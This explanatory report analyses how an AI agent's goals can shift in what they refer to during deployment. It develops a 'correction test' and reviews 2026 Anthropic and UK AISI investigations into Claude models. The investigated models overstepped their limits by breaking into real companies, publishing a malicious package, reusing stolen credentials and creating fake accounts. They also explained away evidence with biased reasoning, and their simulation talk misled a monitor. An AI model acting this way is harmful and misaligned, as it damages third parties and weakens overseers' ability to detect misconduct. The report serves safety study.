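# Shifts in what an AI agent's goals refer to while the agent is in use

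## How a goal can pick out different things without retraining

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a language model, to carry out tasks such as reading mail, running code, searching the web and placing orders. People give the agent its goals in ordinary words, which the agent has to interpret. For example, an office assistant might be told to serve the user and avoid harm. Before it can follow these instructions, it has to decide who the user is, which could be whoever opened the account, whoever is typing now, or a colleague who has just emailed a request. It also has to decide which events are real, because deleting a customer database does serious harm if the customers exist but none if a tester made them up.

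Philosophers call the things a word applies to its extension. A goal's extension is the actual people, things or events that the agent treats as falling under it. This depends partly on the agent's picture of the situation, meaning what it currently takes to be true about where it is, whom it deals with and whether events are real, and partly on a criterion, the rule by which the goal picks things out given that picture. For example, "the user is the person who owns this account" is a criterion, while "the person writing to me owns this account" is part of the picture. If either changes, the goal can come to pick out something else while its wording stays the same. This is a reference shift, and it can happen without retraining.

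The possibility matters because developers and testers decide whether an AI system's goals or behaviour are acceptable by testing it before release. An assistant that loyally served its user in every test would pass. If it later mistakes a stranger for the user, it may serve the stranger just as loyally, a failure that the testers will have missed.

### What stays fixed after release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that are set in training and stay fixed unless something updates them. When the model runs, it also has a context, which is the text it uses to produce its next output. The context may include its instructions, the conversation so far, files and the results of earlier actions. Many agents also have a persistent memory, which is text or data that the agent saves and reads back in later sessions.

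Safety testing developed around a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, users receive the same model that testers examined, and the test results hold until the developer releases a new version, which testers can then evaluate.

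An AI system can change even when its weights are frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses z for the system's internal state, which includes its weights, memories, previous inputs and outputs, and anything else that carries over. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a fully frozen system, z never changes, so the distribution depends only on x and a test result applies to every user on every day. If z changes, the same question can get different answers in different sessions, even though the weights stay the same.

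Evaluators would learn little from inspecting z directly, because it is enormous and most of it corresponds to no recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it as capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or telling the truth). They add that this summary leaves out the system's factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record it has memorised, and its affordances, meaning its tools and permissions. Both affect what the system does in particular situations, but neither can be reduced to a general trait.

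What an agent's goals refer to can shift while every measured propensity stays the same. Suppose one line in an assistant's memory wrongly names a supplier as the account holder. The assistant could be as honest, as careful and as ready to protect its user's secrets as it was at release, but it would now treat the supplier as its user and keep those secrets from the real one.

### Three levels of continual learning

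Pacchiardi and colleagues use "continual learning" broadly to mean any automatic adaptation after release. They sort it by where the adaptation is stored.

In-context continual learning happens within one session. The system accumulates information turn by turn, which affects its responses, and loses it all when the session ends. Ordinary chatbots and agents already work this way. Storage-based continual learning adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later turns or sessions, so what it learns lasts beyond the conversation even though its weights stay the same. Examples include chatbot memory features, agents that edit their own files, and systems that retrieve documents from a growing archive. In parameter-based continual learning, experience after release changes the system's own parameters, and the change persists across sessions. This usually means changing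 the weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to an agent's architecture.

A single system can combine all of these. Storage and parameter updates can be private to one user or pooled across many, and pooling can spread one mistaken conclusion much further. The definition excludes new versions released by a developer and one-off fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) requested by a user, because these are deliberate changes and someone can rerun the tests afterwards.

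The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval. It draws this line because somebody can delete a harmful retrieved document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. But Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field today largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context. The broader sense, which includes changes to context, is the useful one for reference shifts, because a stranger can pass for the user within a single conversation without any change to the weights.

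Some changes are still easier to undo than others, though this difference does not match the levels exactly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes whether updates are legible, so that a person can read what the system has learned, and bounded, so that the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. Stored text is usually more legible than altered weights, but a memory can also be opaque, and researchers may find ways to interpret some weight updates. And although a bad note is easy to delete, someone has to find it first.

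### Four kinds of change

The level of learning indicates where a change is stored and roughly how long it will last, but not what kind of change it is. For example, the context, a file or the weights can each hold a false belief about the user or a new idea of what "user" means.

Suppose the office assistant works for an accountant named Ruth, and a supplier writes from an address that looks like hers. The assistant takes the message to be from Ruth and sends off her client list. Its criterion, that the user is the owner of the account, has not changed. Only its belief about who is writing has changed, and given that belief, it did what a loyal assistant would do.

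Now suppose the assistant knows that the supplier is a supplier, but after weeks of handling his requests, it has come to count anyone who regularly gives it work as "the user". Its criterion for "the user" has changed, while its beliefs about him are accurate. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives a broader example. An agent thinks about what "people" covers, concludes that it includes some kinds of animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion. Its values of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people keep their wording but now apply to a different group.

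Herd uses this to support a general claim, that new beliefs can functionally change goals, and sets beside it the case of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The two examples come apart once picture and criterion are separate. The child may have cared about animals all along and simply not known what was on the plate, in which case only the picture moved. The agent that widens "people" may have learned no new fact about animals or AIs. It may have redrawn a boundary. (It may also have done so because it came to believe something about what AIs feel, and then the picture has a share in the change.)

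A goal can also stop influencing what an agent does, even though it still picks out the same things. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to reconcile a long set of invoices until the totals agree. Many steps in, it alters a figure to make them agree. If asked, it would correctly say who its user is and that false accounts would harm her, but this knowledge did not influence what it did. Researchers often call the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its given goal "goal drift", a term that covers this case and the previous ones. Because the term describes behaviour whatever the cause, observing goal drift does not by itself show whether a picture changed, a criterion changed, or neither did.

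The last possibility applies only to systems that learned from human writing. A language model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. If the exchange with the supplier begins to read like a crime story, the model may write what an accomplice would write and, if it controls tools, do what an accomplice would do. "The user" then refers to whoever gives the orders in the story. The model is acting out a new role, so it would be misleading to say that it has come to believe the supplier is its owner or has revised its idea of ownership. When the role ends, the old behaviour may return without anyone correcting a false belief.

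These can occur together, and one can lead to another. A role may bring false beliefs with it, and a belief may become a rule if the agent holds it long enough and bases many decisions on it. But they need different remedies. Better evidence about who is writing would have helped with the forged address but not with the altered invoices.

### The correction test

One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the true facts and see whether the goal again picks out what it did before. This correction test is proposed in this report and is not an established procedure. For the forged address, a tester would restore the assistant to the moment before it sent the client list, add reliable evidence that the message came from the supplier, and let it decide again. If it now refuses, it most likely sent the list the first time because it had a new picture of the facts. If it accepts the evidence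 and still sends the list, there is some other cause.

Further trials can narrow down the cause. If a goal has stopped affecting what the assistant does, a reminder that adds no new facts may restore it. If the assistant is playing a role, asking it to step out may end the role, while giving it the same facts within the story may only add them to the plot. If the assistant has the facts, retains the goal and isn't playing a role, but still treats the supplier as its user, the natural explanation is that its criterion for who counts as its user has changed.

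The test's most serious weakness is that a model may only act as if it has been corrected. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system under test may behave strategically, for instance by changing what it explores once it recognises the test environment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a milder route to the same result, in which a model that learns while in use comes to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic style and behaves more cautiously around them. A message announcing that the customers are real after all is typical of what an evaluator would write, so the model may stop because it recognises a warning, without any change in how it represents the customers. A restored decision therefore shows that the behaviour has come back, but is weaker evidence of why.

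The correction "These customers are real" gives the agent a fact but also reminds it of harm. To separate the two effects, a tester would need a comparison run with an equally forceful reminder that adds no new information, such as "remember to avoid harm". If that reminder alone restores the behaviour, the agent's false belief may not have been the cause.

A failed correction is also ambiguous, because the agent may reasonably doubt it, especially if earlier messages in the same context were deceptive. If it does doubt the correction, its beliefs about the situation haven't changed. The tester has to establish that the agent believed the correction before attributing the failure to the agent's criterion.

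Testing how a goal responds to the true facts requires someone to know those facts, which is easy enough for a mail address. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical model that values the welfare of conscious beings and later adopts the view that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive it, does not exist. The model might go on valuing what the ordinary concept covers, attach the value to something more basic in its new view of the world, or conclude that nothing has value. Testers can't give the model the correct theory of consciousness and see which it does, because nobody knows which theory is correct.

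### A worked example

A small calculation brings out the difference between a changed picture and a changed criterion. Suppose an agent is carrying out a security exercise and has found a way into a server. Breaking in brings a benefit B. If the server belongs to a real company, the break-in also does harm H, and if it is a simulation there is no harm. The agent assigns probability p to the target's being simulated, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. It acts if the benefit is larger:

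B > (1 − p) × H

Let B be 5 and H be 100. The agent then acts only if p is above 0.95. At p = 0.90 the expected harm is 10, so it holds back. At p = 0.98 the expected harm is 2, so it goes ahead. Its view of what counts as harm is the same in both cases; only p differs. If the server is real and someone shows the agent records that bring p down to 0.10, the expected harm rises to 90 and the agent stops, which means it passes the correction test.

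An agent can have accurate probabilities and still do damage under this rule. Over many decisions at a well-founded p of 0.96, one target in twenty-five will be real. By the agent's own calculation, acting is still worthwhile each time, because the gain of 5 exceeds the expected harm of 4. If this is a fault, it lies in the values of B and H. A designer who set H at 1,000 would raise the threshold to 0.995.

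If the agent classes a real target as "part of the exercise" and counts harm to anything in that class as zero, the condition becomes 5 > (1 − p) × 0, which is true at every value of p. The agent then acts even when it is certain that the target is real, and correcting p no longer changes its decision.

The discount can be partial. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the share of the harm that the agent still counts, so that it acts if B > (1 − p) × w × H. With w = 1 this is the original rule. With w = 0.5 the threshold for p falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and with w = 0.1 it falls to 0.50. The agent acts against a target it knows to be real only when w is below B/H, here 0.05. This creates another gap in the correction test, because an agent can pass even after its criterion has changed a lot. An agent with w = 0.1 counts only a tenth of the harm it used to count, but if someone corrects its p to 0.10,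 it calculates the expected harm as 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the benefit of 5, so it stops. To detect a partial change like this, a tester would have to repeat the correction with larger benefits or smaller harms and find the point at which the agent starts to act.

The phrase "part of the exercise" also has two readings. It may express a belief, for example that the company has agreed to let testers attack it. The agent is then wrong about this as well as about the simulation, and correcting it means telling it both that the company exists and that it gave no permission. The criterion has changed only if the agent accepts both statements and still counts the harm as nothing. The case resembles one that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026, in which some of the models had reached the systems of three real organisations during security tests.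 *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that these tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments.

The inequality is a considerable simplification. A language-model agent doesn't store B, p, H and w as separate values that an engineer could look up, so an observer has to infer which of them changed by watching how the agent behaves as the evidence and the stakes vary.

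### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) raised the concern, before present-day language models existed, that an agent's goal might stop referring to anything in the world as the agent learns. The paper describes a formally defined agent that predicts the results of its actions with a model of its environment, which de Blanc calls its ontology. A utility function assigns a number to each state in that model, and the agent tries to reach states with high numbers. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the utility function may be undefined in the new model, because its terms refer to states or objects that the new model doesn't contain.

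De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers wrote the goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which has no clearly defined atoms and may contain no reference to them, it cannot compute how good a given state is. It must resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

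One way around this is to define the goal over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whichever model the agent uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, any reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and an agent might interfere with the system that produces the signal.

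De Blanc proposes translating between the agent's old model, O₀, and its new one, O₁. The agent's utility function U is defined on O₀, so de Blanc constructs a mapping φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀. The agent can then assign a new state the utility of the old state it maps to, which gives the composite function U∘φ. The mapping may be probabilistic. For example, if a new state corresponds half to one old state and half to another, its value is the average of their utilities.

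De Blanc chooses φ so that the two models can simulate each other closely. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensory input. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of mappings, one in each direction, that minimizes the total.

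In the test case, the agent believes a corridor has four places in a row and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five places. The search matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. As hoped, the translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else.

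If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of its four places, the same mapping would give a value of 1 to the new fourth place and about 0.5 to the new middle. It is hard to say whether the programmer would have intended this, because the programmer had no view about a place that did not exist in the original model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too computationally demanding for large ones. Even on the corridor, the search found several local optima, and the mapping above is the best of ten runs.

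In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) restates the problem as one of connecting models to goals so that changing the model does not change the goal's effect in the world. Pärnpuu argues that this is a family of problems. The new model may describe the same things in finer or coarser detail, as with atoms and subatomic particles. The detail may stay the same while the context changes, as with a pointing finger, which is neutral in one culture and a grave insult in another. Or the object of the goal may turn out not to exist, as when someone asks a system to find a sister they do not have. Pärnpuu also notes that programmers may specify a goal explicitly or leave it implicit in how they train the system.

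Language-model agents are at the implicit end. They have no explicit utility function over a list of states, so de Blanc's φ cannot be applied to them. They are guided by a sentence in the context, such as "serve the user", and by whatever training has built into the weights about how to act on such sentences. In the middle of a job, they usually revise their beliefs about ordinary matters, such as who sent a message or whether a server is real, rather than replace one physics with another. In de Blanc's framework, most of these revisions would count as uncertainty about which state the world is in, within an unchanged model.

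A language model keeps its old vocabulary when its picture of the world changes, so a person can still correct it in plain words. But its failures are harder to notice than those of de Blanc's agent, which cannot plan until somebody resolves its ontological crisis. For a language model, some reading of "the user" always fits the current context, and the model can keep working under a new reading without any sign that it has changed. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that this was not yet a practical problem, because programmers controlled how a system represented the world and could step in by hand. They have no chance to do so when an assistant revises its picture between one message and the next.

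## Real companies taken for simulated ones in Anthropic's 2026 tests

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models found a way into a computer system and had to judge whether its owner existed, which is roughly the choice in the worked example above. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is Anthropic's first account of what happened. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret data (the flag) on another machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

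Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

### What the three models did

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It was trying to find a user's name in the systems of a made-up company, made no progress, and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. In all four runs, it recognised that this company was real in the reasoning text it writes between actions. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the company was real never led it to stop, and it got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data.

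Claude Mythos 5 read in a fictional company's documents that staff were to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then went back to believing it was in a simulation. It concluded that somebody had staged the whole environment because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and because the system clocks showed the year 2026. Both the authorities and the date were real. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so that it was public, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. It believed that the scanners that had installed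 its package were scripted actors in the exercise.

In the last run, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it searched more widely and broke into a real company's application, treating everything it found as part of the exercise. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded without prompting that the target was real, and stopped.

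Each of these runs contains a rough correction test, in which the facts came from the internet rather than a tester. The research model accepted the facts and stopped, so it passes, and the most natural explanation of its attack is that it mistook the company for a simulated one. Mythos 5 met the same kind of evidence and explained it away. It never accepted the correction, at least in what it wrote, so its run doesn't show what it would have done had it believed the company was real. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real and carried on. This looks like a failure, but it may also have wrongly believed that the company had agreed to take part, and nothing in the run corrected that belief.

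### Anthropic's reading in July

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to false beliefs and said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did what the exercise asked, in most cases wrongly believing that the environment was a simulation. When a model recognized that a system was real, it assumed the system was part of the challenge. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It added that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

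That is a reference shift caused only by the models' picture of their situation. On this account, the models still counted an attack on a real company as harm, and "avoid harm" failed to protect the real companies only because the models believed they were fictional.

The models' mistake was partly understandable. Security exercises commonly include realistic detail, so a realistic target is not by itself clear evidence of a real one, and Anthropic's prompt had given the models false information. But the company conceded that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number.

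Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the three models had recognised that its target was real and stopped, which is consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately. It also warned against reading much into this, since these were three isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, and each model had a different exercise and saw different evidence.

### The September assessment

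In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic retreated from much of its July interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. After a longer investigation, it named two recurring kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

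The July search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. After trying to give up seven more times, the model accessed a third party's machine, took it for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the attacks as aimed at the exercise's own infrastructure, and in 1% it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to somebody unrelated. It never described its environment as simulated. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

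For the first three incidents, Anthropic ran a test very similar to the correction test. Its researchers repeatedly restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, with the evidence edited, and let it continue, which they call resampling. In some trials they also wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, which they call a prefill.

| Model and restarting point | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
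|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, exploring the network | Nothing, or added signs that the systems were real, or added signs that they were fake | Acted outside the test environment in roughly 74–89% of trials, whatever the condition |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | The same three conditions | Acted outside it in about 45% of trials, whatever the condition |
| Mythos 5, further condition | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | Never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of trials looked for a simulated way to upload it |
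| Research model, where it had originally stopped | Nothing | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of trials |
| Research model, same point | Company's name and details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Research model, same point | A prefill asserting a simulation, a neutral one, or one asserting that the company was real | 0%, 14% and 100% |
| Opus 4.7, facing the real company's site | Nothing | Acted against the site in about 69% of trials |
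| Opus 4.7, same site | A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7, same site | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same site | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 is the easiest to interpret. More proof that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect of a model that already believed it. When researchers interrupted the run and asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time, and it thought the likeliest explanation was an arrangement between the company and the organisers. Correcting the belief about permission is what reduced the attacks. So the picture did most of the work here, though a different part of the picture from the one that Anthropic stressed in July. (The operator's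 note is weaker evidence about belief, since it is an order, and a model may obey an order without changing its mind about anything.)

However, Opus 4.7's belief that it was authorised was weak. In the replays, it raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked in a follow-up who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. That question is leading, and Anthropic found that wording affected the answers. Still, the model could have checked its assumption at any point and did not.

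The research model looks worse than it did in July. When the researchers replayed the point where it had stopped, it nearly always kept attacking for the next ten actions. Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability of it stopping within a hundred actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If continuing once made it more likely to continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

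The model acted on the true facts once it took them in. It stopped in every trial in which its reasoning began by stating that the company was real. The researchers had written that statement themselves, so a better test was to replay an earlier stretch of the run, where the model had spent about 50,000 tokens (units of text, mostly words or parts of words) investigating whether its internet was real. When it was given only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it did not attack the real targets in any trial, but it continued the task and always looked for another target that might be simulated.

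Mythos 5's results were the least clear-cut. Adding signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of trials in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. It then stopped when a single statement told it plainly that the host was on the public internet.

Those two results can be reconciled. In the inequality from the worked example, B > (1 − p) × H, saying "this might be real" is compatible with any probability of a simulation, p, short of certainty. Weak evidence could have lowered p slightly but left it above the threshold, while the flat statement could have brought it far below. On this reading, Mythos 5 passes the correction test, and the experiment shows how large a risk to real people it would accept. That depends on how much weight it gives harm against finishing the task, which is what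 Anthropic calls recklessness. A criterion that counted only a small share of the harm would produce the same behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers also tried inserting a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of trials. The rate fell to 55% after one intervening turn of the model's own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. The other two models showed the same pattern. The original prompt had named no scope, so the message added information, and we can't tell from the 90% figure whether the goal had lapsed or the model had lacked a fact. The decline is more informative because the message was still in the context after three turns, and Mythos 5 had all the same facts. The message had less influence on what the model did next, which involves neither the picture nor the criterion.

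### Honest mistake or motivated reasoning

Someone can arrive at a false belief because the evidence happened to be misleading or because the belief is convenient. In practice, the difference is whether they would have believed the same thing if less had depended on it. In the inequality, p should come from the evidence, and the decision should follow from p. In motivated reasoning, the wish to act determines p.

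In the September assessment, researchers took each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was dealing with, showed it on its own to a separate copy of the model, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in 1% of its actions.

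The two figures measure different things, so the gap is smaller than it appears. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could leave unaddressed, as it did 27% of the time. But in 72% of cases the original model described the output as part of the simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the copies' judgement. Anthropic found a smaller gap for the research model, whose copies judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the run itself.

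An honest agent could also produce some of this gap, because the copies had not read a prompt from Anthropic saying there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its operator should start with high odds on a simulation and discount each realistic detail. But the details accumulate. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulated one. Ten independent signs multiply the odds of reality by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes the odds about even, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The signs were not independent, since a single very good replica of the internet would account for all of them. By the end, though, that replica would have had to include a payment company's checkout page and a set of commercial malware scanners, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether such a replica existed.

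The change in the model's answers over time is further evidence against an honest mistake. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the PyPI plan, around action 70, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real kept coming in. The share also jumped to about 40% just after the system summarized the model's long context for the second time, so the belief seems to have depended a good deal on how the model's past reasoning was written down.

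The share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

In one such exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it should have reconsidered the action, but instead it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. With the worked example's benefit of 5 and harm of 100, a 5% chance of a real target makes the expected harm equal to the benefit. The revision lowers the expected harm to between 1 and 2.

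It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 internally represented these environments as real while calling them simulated. Anthropic used two tools that try to identify concepts in a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool described the environment as real, though the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. That tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weakly suggestive at most. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

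The results support different conclusions for different models. Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption about permission, and correcting it mostly worked. The research model read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, but it admitted this when asked (60% of its answers conceded the bias in full) and respected the facts once it had accepted them. Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation, as Anthropic said in July, but the evidence suggests that it did so partly because its reasoning was skewed towards the task. This kind of reference shift is hard to guard against because the usual remedy for a misunderstanding is better evidence, and Mythos 5 was good at explaining evidence away.

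Anthropic also removed the pressure of the task by giving the research model a working command for ending an impossible task without penalty. When restarted just after its target had gone, the model gave up within four turns in every trial. When restarted while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of trials.

An agent's distorted reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the repeated references to a simulation led it to the same conclusion. When the reasoning text was removed, it flagged about 50%.

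### Newer models and the 82% figure

Resampling also allowed a fairer comparison than July's, since several models could continue the same transcript from the same point. At a point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn in about 23% of trials, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, held back in 100% and about 85%. But at a point where the research model had started on its target's neighbours, both it and Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back in about 38% of trials. This undoes much of the impression from July, when the research model was the one that stopped. The new comparison is also limited, because models were often continuing another model's run, and only for one turn.

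The 82% figure that press reports often give for Mythos 5 comes from a different experiment. Anthropic built new, fully simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5 did not write in any of its harmful runs that both the infrastructure and the people were real. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. This resembles the original incident, except that here the model was right, so the experiment cannot distinguish a biased conclusion from a correct one. The program running these exercises is also designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the absolute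 rates are probably too high.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the bias. Many training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may have become too ready to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it released the version trained without them because employees found that one more usable. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

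### Outside investigations and criticism

The closest thing to an independent check comes from another incident with the same model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

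AISI's researchers then replicated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

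The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a condition very like the correction test. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attack did not fall. The article also reports that whenever the model's justifications were mistaken, they were mistaken in favour of the target being simulated. Honest errors would presumably sometimes go the other way, so this is perhaps the clearest sign of motivated reasoning in any of the investigations.

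The AISI result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the upload. One possible explanation is where the corrections appeared. Anthropic put its line in the output of the system the model was using, as a technical fact about the host. AISI put its correction in a summary, which the model could dismiss once the simulated surroundings gave it a reason to. If the model never believed the summary, the result doesn't show how it would act on a correction it did believe. This explanation fits less easily with the cases where the model said that people would be harmed but attacked anyway. In those cases, the model described the situation correctly but did not act accordingly. Either what it said did not reflect what was driving it, or it had come to give real harm too little weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour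 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The same uncertainty applies to Siren, an Anthropic test from November that gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened test environments. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) puts the rate at which models misused off-limits resources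 at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Spelling out the rules of the environment reduced attempts to get past its limits, which is consistent with the effect of the notice about access on Opus 4.7.

Some outside criticism concerns where the blame belongs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for evaluations, because a single partner had built all four faulty exercises. It also says Mythos 5 acted on a false premise and defended it against contrary evidence, which acknowledges the misconfiguration without excusing the model. A sharper complaint is that Anthropic used the July interpretation to its advantage. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, accuses it of telling Congress that the incidents were best understood as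 a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and of later retreating from that claim. The September assessment still identifies a configuration error as the proximate cause of the incidents, but adds that the error exposed a second failure in the models.

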